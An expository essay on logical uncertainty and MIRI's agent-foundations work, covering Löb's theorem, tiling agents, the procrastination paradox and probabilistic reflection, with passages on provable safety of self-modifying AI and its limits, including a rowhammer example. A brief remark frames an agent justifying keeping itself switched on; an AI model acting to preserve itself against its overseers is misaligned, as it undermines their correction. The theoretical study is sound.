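# Logical uncertainty and logical induction: the move from proof to probability in agent foundations, and its relation to guaranteed-safe AI

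## Two kinds of uncertainty, and why probability theory covers only one

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out. A programmer who has read every line of a program but cannot tell what it will print is logically uncertain, as is someone who knows how to calculate π but does not know its 87,653rd digit. Standard probability theory deals instead with uncertainty that observing the world can remove, and its axioms leave no room for uncertainty about the result of a calculation. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this gap as early as 1950. In the 2010s it became a central problem in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, where researchers asked what a well-designed AI should believe about computations it has not finished.

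Those researchers first modelled an AI that acts only on what it can prove, then turned to agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. What did this move achieve, and what did it leave unsolved? Did it anticipate guaranteed-safe AI, a later family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, or did it address a different problem?

### A coin and a digit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire, and an observer who knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs. The observer can still be unsure of the output in two different ways. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, or the algorithm may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which the observer has not worked out.

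Doubt about the coin is empirical uncertainty, meaning doubt about the state of the world that only observation can settle. The observer could settle the doubt about the digit by calculation alone. Most real situations involve both kinds. A poker player does not know which cards the opponent holds, and may also not have worked out what follows from the cards already on the table. Terminology varies, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper on AI safety, uses "computational uncertainty" for doubt that comes from limited computing resources.

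It feels natural to assign probabilities under both kinds of uncertainty. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) observes that most people would give each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of π a probability of about one in ten, even though the digit is not random and nobody has the computing power to find it. The one-in-ten figure does not come from a theorem. The digits form one fixed, computable sequence, and mathematicians have proved little about it except that it never settles into a repeating cycle, according to *Digits of pi* (2025). The belief that the digits are evenly distributed rests largely on statistics, such as Peter Trueb's 2016 analysis of some 22 trillion computed digits.

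Primes provide an example in which the probability changes. By the prime number theorem, a whole number N picked without further thought has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Noticing that its last digit is odd doubles the estimate to about 1 in 115, and dividing by 3 and finding a remainder raises it to about 1 in 77. N was prime or composite all along, and these revisions used no outside information. A satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty ought to explain why they are reasonable.

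Famous conjectures are less stable examples than digits, because someone may prove them. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, which then had plenty of evidence but no proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians had put it through several proof-checkers by the next day. The hypothesis was already true before the proof, and only the amount of reasoning anyone had done about it changed.

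### Theories, proofs and Gödel's second theorem

Logicians define "follows from" precisely by using a theory, which is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving new statements from them. A program must be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or comes from earlier statements by a rule, and the last statement is a theorem. Checking a proof is therefore mechanical, though finding one may not be.

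The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a theory of the whole numbers. It has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if zero has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. PA can prove the result of any computation that eventually stops, so it can either prove or disprove the statement "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7".

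A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is a minimal requirement, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A consistent theory need not be sound, but explaining why requires Gödel's work first.

Kurt Gödel found a way to encode statements and proofs as numbers. This turns "There is a PA proof of this statement" into a claim that a certain kind of number exists, and one can reason about it in PA like any other claim in arithmetic. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, distinguishes between observing from outside PA that a proof exists and writing a sentence within PA that asserts it exists. The difficulties that follow all concern sentences within PA that make this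 assertion.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. His second gives an example, which is that no such theory can prove its own consistency. (Levine points out that this is a special case of a later result, Löb's theorem.) Such a theory cannot prove its own soundness either. If PA could prove that everything it proves is true, it could also prove that it never proves 0 equals 1, and therefore that it is consistent.

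The theorem concerns what a theory can prove about itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses, it leaves open whether mathematicians can establish the theory's consistency by other means. Set theory, which is much stronger than PA, proves that PA is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding "PA is consistent" to PA as a new axiom produces a larger theory with the same limitation. A proof that a theory is consistent always has to use assumptions that the theory itself cannot prove.

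The second theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA produces no contradiction, because PA cannot refute that axiom. But the axiom is false, and the new theory proves it in one line, so the theory is unsound.

### Why every theorem must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2

A Bayesian measures belief by probabilities and revises them by Bayes' theorem after new observations. Three axioms suffice for probabilities of statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives them as follows: no probability is negative; every logical truth has probability 1; and if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

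From these it takes two lines to show that a statement can never be more probable than anything it implies. Suppose A implies B. Then B holds in two cases that do not overlap: A is true, or B is true without A. So

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A),

and since the last term cannot be negative, P(A) ≤ P(B). Applied to coins the rule is plain common sense: "heads on both tosses" cannot be likelier than "heads on the first toss".

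The rule has a strange result in arithmetic, which Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate with the same digit. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then φ is a truth of arithmetic, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the rule, P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ), so a Bayesian who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ, without calculating any digits of π. If the digit is not 7, the same argument makes the Bayesian certain that φ is false. Either way, assigning φ the sensible probability of one in ten violates the axioms. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

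Nothing in pure logic leads from 1 + 1 = 2 to a digit of π, so the argument arguably relies on a loose sense of "implies". Yuan's formulation avoids this problem by giving probability 1 to the axioms of PA and requiring the probabilities to agree with logic, so that logically equivalent statements get equal probabilities. Every theorem of PA then gets probability 1, and only statements that PA neither proves nor refutes, such as its own consistency, can remain uncertain. This is nearly the reverse of what a working reasoner needs, which is a way to be uncertain about statements that an hour's calculation would settle.

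The probability axioms also make mathematical learning impossible. To update on a newly proved theorem T, a Bayesian replaces P(A) with P(A and T)/P(T). But P(T) was already 1, so the fraction equals P(A). On this account, the person testing the large number for primality should not have assigned a probability of 1 in 230, and learned nothing from dividing by 3.

Probability theory requires a probability of exactly 1 for every sentence that follows from the axioms and 0 for every sentence that contradicts them. Garriga Alonso (2018), in *Logical Induction*, a talk at Cambridge, notes that no program can meet this requirement in general. Requiring probability 1 for every truth of arithmetic, including those that PA cannot prove, is harder still. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that no formula of arithmetic can even define such probabilities.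 Such a formula would also define truth in arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula does. When they use provability instead of truth, they get probabilities that arithmetic can define but that no program can compute, however fast the hardware.

Philosophers have not simply dropped the axioms because there is a serious argument for them. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that someone whose degrees of belief break the axioms will accept a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money, which they took as a sign of irrationality. Suppose a person gives φ a probability of one in ten. They should be willing to pay 9 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is a 7, and 89 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is not. Mathematics alone determines which of the two tickets is worthless, so buying that ticket is a sure loss.

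But only someone who has computed the digit can be sure of the loss. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the example of a first-year student who has just learned to test formulas with truth tables and is given ((p → q) → p) → p, a logical truth known as Peirce's law. It is not irrational for the student to start out unsure and grow more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true, although the axioms require certainty from the start. Pettigrew's remedy, which develops a 1967 proposal by Ian Hacking, is to count a bet as a sure loss only if it loses in every situation that the person has not yet ruled out. The full requirement of omniscience then applies only to ideal agents with unlimited computation and storage.

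Logical omniscience offers no guidance to a limited reasoner, though some philosophers defend it as a standard of ideal rationality and may be right about ideal reasoners. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Hacking's looser rule permits the student or the digit-guesser to be uncertain but doesn't specify which probability to choose before the implication has been proved.

### An AI that can read its own code

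The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI smarter than humans, took up this problem for practical reasons. Its research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), argues that testing alone cannot justify confidence in such a system, since it may find plans that no tester imagined. One would also want a theory of what the system is supposed to be doing. Chess programmers had such a theory in Claude Shannon's 1950 account of chess as a search through a tree of moves. Nobody could search the whole tree, but programmers could use the account to understand what their shortcuts were approximating. The agenda lists logical uncertainty among the parts that a theory of smarter-than-human AI still lacks. The name "agent foundations" came slightly later, and a July 2016 note on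 MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announces the new title, chosen to distinguish this programme from a second one.

An idealised AI that reasons about its own code faces logical uncertainty. It can read the whole program, so there may be nothing left to observe, but it does not know what the program will do in some future situation because it has not run that computation. The same is true of an improved version of itself that it might build. It cannot solve the problem by running the new version on every possible case in advance, because a successor whose every choice the original could compute beforehand would be no smarter than the original. The problem also arises with other agents. In Levine's example, a program can read the source code of an unfamiliar program and needs a degree of confidence about whether that program will cooperate before any proof is available.

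Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that probabilities over sentences of logic might not capture how a realistic agent would reason. They thought these probabilities were a useful place to start, since a sentence of PA can express what any given program outputs. For the most dangerous decisions, though, they began with proof. Engineers use formal logic when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and an AI about to rewrite itself would seem to need it at least as much. Ideally, such an AI could reason that its successor thinks the way it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. Gödel's second theorem rules out the middle step, where the AI concludes that its own reasoning is sound.

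## Why an agent that acts only on proofs cannot trust its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff modeled this difficulty precisely. They asked whether an agent could approve the construction of a similar agent with the same goal, which could approve another in turn, and so on without end. They called agents that can do this "tiling" agents, because the design repeats like the pattern on a tiled floor. An agent whose design does not tile must either refuse to build an improved version of itself or change something about how it decides each time it builds one.

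### An agent with one rule

The agent in the model reasons in a theory T that includes PA. Its goal G is a statement it wants to be true. It follows one rule, which is to take an action b only after finding a proof in T of "if I take b, then G". Suppose such an agent, A, runs a dam, and G is the statement that the reservoir never overflows. A may open a gate once it has proved that opening the gate keeps the reservoir from overflowing.

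Building another agent is also an action, so the same rule covers it. Suppose A could hand the dam over to B, which has the same goal, the same theory and the same rule but runs on a faster computer. B looks at least as safe as A. To approve the handover, A must prove that it leads to G. Since A cannot work out all of B's choices in advance, it has to argue from B's rule instead:

1. B will take an action b only if T proves "if b, then G".
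2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So B will take b only if b really does lead to G.

A can establish line 1 by reading B's code, and line 3 follows from the first two. The problem is line 2, which asserts that T is sound. T is the only theory A has, so A would need T to prove its own soundness. The mathematician Benja Fallenstein, interviewed in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), pointed out that this is odd because the agent cannot accept line 2 even though its programmers do. If they didn't, they would have given it a different theory.

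### Löb's theorem

Gödel's second theorem prevents T from proving that everything it proves is true. A needs to trust T only about statements of the form "if b, then G", but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that T cannot prove its own reliability even on those statements.

Write □φ for the sentence of arithmetic that asserts "T proves φ". Löb's theorem states:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

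The sentence □φ → φ means only that φ is true if T can prove it. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this sentence only if it can prove φ itself, so T cannot guarantee that a proof of φ would be trustworthy unless such a proof exists.

The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with "not φ" added as an axiom.

- T′ proves "not □φ", because □φ would imply φ, which T′ denies.
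- "Not □φ" says that T does not prove φ. This amounts to saying that T′ is consistent, since adding "not φ" to T produces a contradiction exactly when T proves φ.
- T′ therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so T′ is inconsistent.
- Adding "not φ" to T thus produces a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

Now let φ be "if b, then G". If T proved its own reliability about φ, that is, □φ → φ, for every action b, then by Löb's theorem it would prove "if b, then G" for every action b, including blowing up the dam, so an agent using T could take any action. If T proved □ψ → ψ for every statement ψ, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

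So if T is useful as a guide to action, it does not prove line 2, and A cannot approve B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. It makes A refuse a change that an outside observer can see is safe, but it does not make A dangerous. A can still approve some successors. For example, if B could only open one of three gates, and A had already proved each one safe, A could approve B without trusting B's reasoning, but B's intelligence would then add nothing.

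### Running down the ladder

An agent that acts only on proofs can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be PA plus, for every statement φ, the axiom "if PA proves φ, then φ", and build T₂ from T₁ in the same way. Since PA is sound, so are the other two. T₂ proves that T₁ is reliable, and T₁ proves that T₀ is, but none of the three proves this of itself.

Suppose a grandparent reasons in T₂, a parent in T₁ and a child in T₀. The grandparent can complete the three-line argument about the parent because one of its axioms is that T₁ is reliable. It does not need to examine the child separately, because the parent will build the child only after proving in T₁ that doing so serves G, and the grandparent already trusts proofs in T₁. The parent approves the child by the same argument, using its axiom that T₀ is reliable. The child has no axiom about PA's reliability,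 so it cannot approve an exact copy of itself, only successors that use some weaker part of arithmetic.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later critique, summarises the result as a rule that an agent can trust another agent only if the other's reasoning system is strictly weaker, where "trust" means formally proving that the other's conclusions will be true. The critique adds that the rule also applies when an agent reasons about its own future behaviour. If an agent's future self counts as its successor, the agent cannot justify leaving itself switched on.

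Each generation can also prove less than the last, even though it is meant to be smarter. For example, T₂ proves that T₁ is consistent, but T₁ does not. Starting at a higher level only delays the point at which the levels run out, since a thousand levels allow a thousand generations. An agent could start with a theory that combines all the finite levels, but it would then have to choose a successor at some particular finite level, and each later generation would again have to use a lower one.

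### A countdown with no stated length

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered some technical ways round the obstacle. One of them gives every generation the same theory by leaving the length of the countdown unspecified. The theory contains a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, without any axiom fixing which one, and it contains this principle of trust:

If κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

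The principle is safe for every value of κ. If κ is 0, it has no effect. If κ is 1, it relies only on the theory being correct when κ is 0, and each higher value relies in the same way on the one below it.

Suppose A's goal on Monday is that the dam does not overflow that day or in the κ days after it. B will take over on Tuesday with an exact copy of A's program, so B will act only on a proof that the dam will hold on Tuesday and for κ days after. A's principle lets it rely on such a proof only with κ replaced by κ − 1, so A can conclude that the dam will hold on Tuesday and for κ − 1 days after. That period ends on the same day as the period in A's goal. Once A has checked for itself that the dam will hold on Monday, it has proved everything its goal requires and can approve B. B can approve C in the same way.

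The design tiles, but it is hard to say why an ideally rational agent should reason this way. For any specific value of κ, trust still ends after κ steps, and the agent avoids the consequences only because its theory does not specify κ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves said that such methods only partly addressed "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

A blunter solution is to change the agent's rule so that it may build any successor that follows the same rule in the same theory, without proving that this serves its goal. The agent can then approve copies of itself immediately. But because the programmers supply this permission and the agent doesn't derive it from an understanding of its goal, it doesn't help the agent judge a successor with a better theory or rule.

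### The procrastination paradox

Trust that never weakens from one agent to the next causes a different problem. In one example, an endless sequence of agents, one for each day, has a button that one of them must press, on any day. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. Each also accepts that whatever the next agent proves is true.

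Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Because it trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button after today, and it leaves the button alone. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* traces the fault to the sequence of logical systems, each of which treats the next as sound. Every system proves the falsehood that someone later will press the button, so none of them is sound. This happens even though no system makes any claim about itself, which seems to keep the agents clear of Löb's theorem. No agent will discover the mistake, because on any given day the button could still be pressed later. The post also reconstructs the paradox without formal proofs, using reflective oracles, which are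 imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Replacing proof with some other source of trust is therefore not enough to avoid the problem.

No real agent has infinitely many successors, and a deadline removes the paradox because the last agent cannot leave the job to a successor. Researchers took the paradox seriously because a person immediately sees, even in the infinite case, that the way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal account of self-trust that permits endless delay is therefore missing something about good reasoning. The κ device avoids this delay when the goal is for someone to press the button within κ days. An agent that wants to wait must prove that waiting works even if κ is 0, when today is the only day left. It cannot prove this, so it presses the button.

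Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, discussed the two problems together. They modelled an agent as an ordinary part of its environment, so that it reasons about its future versions as it would about any other object. In their logical model, naively designed agents either trusted their later versions so freely that they could put off an important task for ever, or could not trust them at all. A workable design would have to lie between these extremes.

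### What MIRI wanted proofs for

MIRI's researchers said repeatedly that they did not plan to build an AI that proves it is safe before doing anything. In the interview, Fallenstein called the proof-seeking agent a "toy model" and said that any practical AI would be uncertain about many things and would have to reason with probabilities. Yudkowsky, announcing the tiling paper, wrote that its contents were very far from how a realistic AI would work. He had chosen formal logic because logicians had already worked out how a theory can refer to itself. He thought that anyone who could not solve the problem in this simple setting was unlikely to solve it in a realistic one.

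They also thought that something like proof would have a part in a real system, because small risks add up over many rewrites. Suppose an AI rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. It is practically certain to go wrong long before the end. For a 99% chance of getting through all billion rewrites, the risk at each would have to be about one in 100 billion. Fallenstein argued that no amount of testing could establish a figure like that, because it depends on how the AI will behave once it is far more capable than anything its designers can simulate.

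Yudkowsky pointed out in 2005 that a proof in a consistent theory does not become less reliable as it gets longer, even if it runs to thousands of steps. If a computer checks the steps, almost all the risk lies in the axioms. These are the same for every rewrite, so an agent that rewrites itself a billion times need not face a billion separate chances of disaster.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, described the limits of mathematical proof in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). He took his examples from cryptography, where "provably secure" systems have a history of failing. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that reading messages in his encryption scheme without the key was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker could read them much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a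 message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's proof was correct, but its definition of an attack didn't cover this one. In another case, the four-page security proof for a digital signature scheme published in 2007 contained an error that nobody noticed, and other researchers broke the scheme two years later.

Muehlhauser concluded that no AI could be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because the formal definition of friendliness might omit something people care about and the reasoning might contain a mistake. He thought an incomplete definition was a much greater danger for friendliness than for security, because defining friendliness takes a lot of philosophy. He summarized his view as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely would not.

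A third gap is between the program and the machine. Fallenstein noted that a cosmic ray can flip a transistor, and expected an AI to prove theorems about its behaviour on ideal hardware, then use probabilities and error correction to handle real hardware. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more worrying example. In a "rowhammer" attack, a program rapidly changes the memory cells on either side of a protected cell until electromagnetic interference alters the protected one. The attack would work even if there were a valid proof from the circuit diagram that no program can change that cell.

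MIRI had not always been so careful in its wording. Muehlhauser at first reported that he could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly", but a year later he added several passages that readers could fairly have taken to mean that. In one from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" and said he saw no other way to aim precisely enough. The 2013 position was more modest about what a proof could deliver, but Fallenstein still expected a future AI to prove theorems about all of its own components, and called formally verified proof the only known way to reach the confidence required.

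### Is the obstacle an artefact of proof?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning at Stanford, was among those who doubted that real systems would ever meet the obstacle. He observed that people predict their own future behaviour fairly well without Löb's theorem getting in their way. Programmers routinely prove facts about software, although in theory no method can do so for every program. An AI could choose changes that were easy to reason about and accept only those that came with a proof of safety.

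Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from this last proposal. Steinhardt found the rule reassuring because he believed that a change proved safe would in fact be safe. The AI cannot make that inference itself, but it needs to. The first AI in a long series cannot examine the design of the millionth, which will rest on principles that neither the first AI nor its programmers understand. It has to reason that the millionth is safe because the one before it builds only safe successors, and so on back to the start.

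The rule can still work if someone other than the agent trusts the proof system. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that programs able to modify themselves should attach a proof to each modification, which would let engineers prove properties of the whole system. Löb's theorem is not a barrier for engineers who assume the proof system is sound, but it becomes one when the program itself has to conclude, within that same proof system, that relying on the proof system will have good results.

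Steinhardt also disputed that keeping risk low over a billion steps required logic, and suggested using a martingale, a tool from probability theory. Suppose a number X between 0 and 1 measures how healthy the AI is, with catastrophe if X ever reaches 0, after which it stays there. Suppose too that no change the AI makes lowers the expected value of X. Then the expected value of X never falls below its starting value. Since X is never more than 1, the probability that X is above 0 is at least the expected value of X. So an AI that starts at X = 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many steps it takes and however random each one is.

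The argument is sound, and it weakens the claim that only proof can stop risks from accumulating. Fallenstein objected that it restated the aim without saying how to reach it, since nobody knew what X should measure or how an AI would establish that a rewrite did not lower X. Steinhardt answered that a restatement can suggest methods, such as allowing a risk only if the AI expects to learn enough from it to reduce later risks. He was right that this widens the choice of methods, but an AI that applied the test to a smarter successor would still need grounds for trusting the successor's judgement.

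Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, argued more broadly in the discussion of the tiling paper that work on any one model was very unlikely to prove relevant, because an advanced AI could be designed in so many ways. He thought it would be better to wait until the first such systems took shape. Yudkowsky answered that ideas carry over from one design to another, as they do throughout computer science, and that a crude model at least lets researchers say exactly what it fails to cover.

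The most important gap in the tiling paper was its treatment of probability. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave only what they called a very crude extension to probabilistic agents, and left open how such an agent should decide whether to modify itself. Part of the difficulty is that new information can change a probability but cannot overturn a proof. If B thinks an action is 99% likely to achieve G, A may know something that would lower the figure to 50%, so A cannot simply adopt B's conclusion.

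Fallenstein doubted that probability would remove the obstacle. Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, along with Tarski's theorem on truth and Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Similar arguments defeat naive ways of assigning probabilities. Others were more hopeful. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent does not have to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. It only has to think this very likely. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile.

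## Probabilistic reflection: a theory that can state its own probabilities

An agent that judges its successor's reasoning very likely sound needs a language that can express degrees of belief, including the agent's own. In 2013 Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, proposed a way to build such a language. He developed it with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in a draft paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They proved that a theory can describe its own probabilities to any chosen precision, though not exactly. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, which announced the draft, called the result a "loophole" in a 1936 theorem by Tarski.

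### Tarski's theorem

Suppose the language of arithmetic had a predicate True that picked out exactly the true sentences. For every sentence φ it would satisfy

True(φ) if and only if φ.

With Gödel's encoding, this predicate leads to a contradiction. For any property the language can express, there is a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. For the property of not being true, this is the liar sentence λ, "This sentence is not true". By construction, λ holds if and only if λ is not true. By the rule for True, λ is true if and only if λ holds. So λ is true if and only if it is not true. Tarski concluded that no language containing arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences.

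Tarski's theorem prevents the agent from stating its own soundness in a single sentence. That sentence would say that everything the agent proves is true, which requires the truth predicate the theorem rules out.

Tarski responded by arranging languages in a hierarchy, in which each language can define truth only for those below it. Set theory, for example, can define truth for the sentences of PA but not for its own. For a self-improving agent, this has the same drawback as the ladder of ever-weaker theories. Other logicians gave the liar sentence a third value between true and false. *Infinitesimally False*, a post that Abram Demski co-wrote, explains why one extra value, such as "half-true", is not enough. If "This sentence is neither true nor half-true" is true or half-true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true.

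Christiano and his co-authors had a more practical objection to leaving sentences undefined. The language provides no test for whether a sentence is undefined, and the undefined sentences include many useful statements about the system itself, as well as contrived paradoxes. They proposed giving these sentences probabilities instead.

### Almost certain of its own beliefs

The construction starts with a theory such as PA or set theory and adds one new symbol, Pr, to its language. A function P, defined outside the language, assigns the actual probabilities to sentences and can be thought of as the beliefs of an ideal reasoner. Pr lets sentences refer to those beliefs. If P(φ) = 0.7, the reasoner gives φ probability 0.7. The sentence "Pr(φ) = 0.7" expresses this within the language, so the reasoner assigns a probability to that sentence too.

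P must be coherent, meaning that it agrees with logic and gives every theorem probability 1. A coherent P is equivalent to a probability distribution over all the consistent ways to assign true or false to every sentence, where P(φ) is the total probability of the assignments that make φ true. One can draw an assignment at random by going through the sentences in order. If the earlier choices leave a sentence open, one makes it true with its conditional probability under P given those choices, and false otherwise.

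Coherence does not make Pr describe P. A coherent reasoner could be certain of φ and also certain that "Pr(φ) = 1" is false. The natural way to rule this out is to require, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that this requirement fails for the same reason as Tarski's truth predicate. It uses a probabilistic liar, a sentence G defined as "Pr(G) < 1".

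- If P(G) is below 1, the requirement makes the reasoner certain that Pr(G) < 1. That is what G states, so P(G) is 1.
- If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that Pr(G) < 1. By the requirement in the other direction, P(G) is below 1.

No value works. The authors therefore kept only one direction:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

Under the reflection principle, whenever a probability lies strictly between two rational numbers, the reasoner is certain that it does. The interval can be arbitrarily narrow but must have some width, so the principle never makes the reasoner certain of the exact value.

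Yudkowsky illustrated the effect with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", or W, written formally as "Pr(W) < 0.3". If P(W) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that, and therefore certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0. If P(W) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain that W is true, so P(W) would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) must be exactly 0.3.

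When the reasoner gives W probability 0.3, it is certain that Pr(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and between any tighter bounds on either side of 0.3. But it is unsure whether Pr(W) is below 0.3. It gives probability 0.3 to "Pr(W) is below 0.3", which is W itself, and 0.7 to "Pr(W) is 0.3 or more". These beliefs are consistent, so the paradox disappears.

The first half of the argument about the liar sentence G still holds, so P(G) must be 1. The reasoner is then certain that Pr(G) is less than 1 but greater than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. In other words, it believes that its probability for G falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every ordinary fraction. This belief is false, since P(G) is exactly 1. In the online discussion of the draft, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that P therefore gives probability 1 to a falsehood. Christiano agreed, replying that P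 can be wrong about itself, but only by an infinitesimal amount.

Demski objected that the principle runs in only one direction. Theories of truth that keep only one half of Tarski's rule tend to count either too many sentences as true or too few, and the new principle seemed to have the first problem. Christiano answered that a version of the missing half follows from the half they kept. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to "Pr(φ) is at least a and at most b", then P(φ) lies in that range. Otherwise P(φ) would be below a or above b, and the reasoner would be certain of that and give the statement probability zero. The only remaining gap is the difference between "less than" and "at most". Christiano said that he would have preferred exact statements but could live without them, since he never relied on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code either.

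Another reader asked whether intervals that include their endpoints would allow a principle that runs in both directions. Yudkowsky replied that they had tried this without success, and W shows the problem. If the principle covered the range from 0.3 to 0.4 inclusive, then P(W) = 0.3 would make the reasoner certain that Pr(W) is at least 0.3. It would then be certain that W is false, so P(W) would have to be 0 rather than 0.3.

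### Why such a P exists

The language contains infinitely many sentences besides W and G, some of which refer to the probabilities of others, and a probability that suits one sentence might conflict with those of the rest. The draft's main theorem is that some P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once.

The case of W alone shows how the proof works. Suppose someone tells the reasoner that its probability for W is x, and it then decides how much to believe W. If x is below 0.3, it should give W probability 1. If x is above 0.3, it should give W probability 0. If x is exactly 0.3, and the reasoner learns x only to within ever-narrower intervals, it cannot tell whether W is true, so any probability from 0 to 1 is acceptable. A graph of the acceptable answers against x stays at height 1 until x = 0.3, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. An answer is self-consistent if it equals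 x, so the self-consistent answers are where the graph meets the diagonal. They meet on the vertical segment, at height 0.3. Without that segment, the graph would jump over the diagonal and no solution would exist.

The full proof does the same for all sentences together.

1. Consider the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the theory. Each one is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for every sentence.
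2. This set is not empty, since any consistent way of settling all the sentences gives an assignment made up of 0s and 1s. It is convex, which means that a weighted average of two coherent assignments is also coherent. It is also compact, which here means that any sequence of assignments has a subsequence that closes in on some assignment in the set.
3. For each assignment P, list every true statement of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b". Match P with all the assignments Q that give probability 1 to every statement on its list.
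4. At least one such Q always exists, because one can interpret the symbol Pr as P itself, which makes the whole list true. Averages of such Qs also qualify.
5. The matching has no gaps. Suppose a sequence of assignments P₁, P₂, … approaches P, and matching assignments Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then from some point on so does every Pₙ(φ). Each Qₙ from there on is certain that Pr(φ) lies between a and b, and therefore Q is too. So Q matches P.

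By the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, any matching with these properties pairs some assignment with itself. That assignment gives probability 1 to every true statement that one of its own probabilities lies in a given open interval, as the reflection principle requires.

Step 5 works only because the principle is slightly imprecise, with intervals that leave out their endpoints. Suppose the values of Pₙ(W) rise towards 0.3 without reaching it. If the intervals included their endpoints, the list for the limit would contain the statement "Pr(W) is at least 0.3 and at most 0.3". No earlier Qₙ would have had to assign that statement probability 1, so Q might not either.

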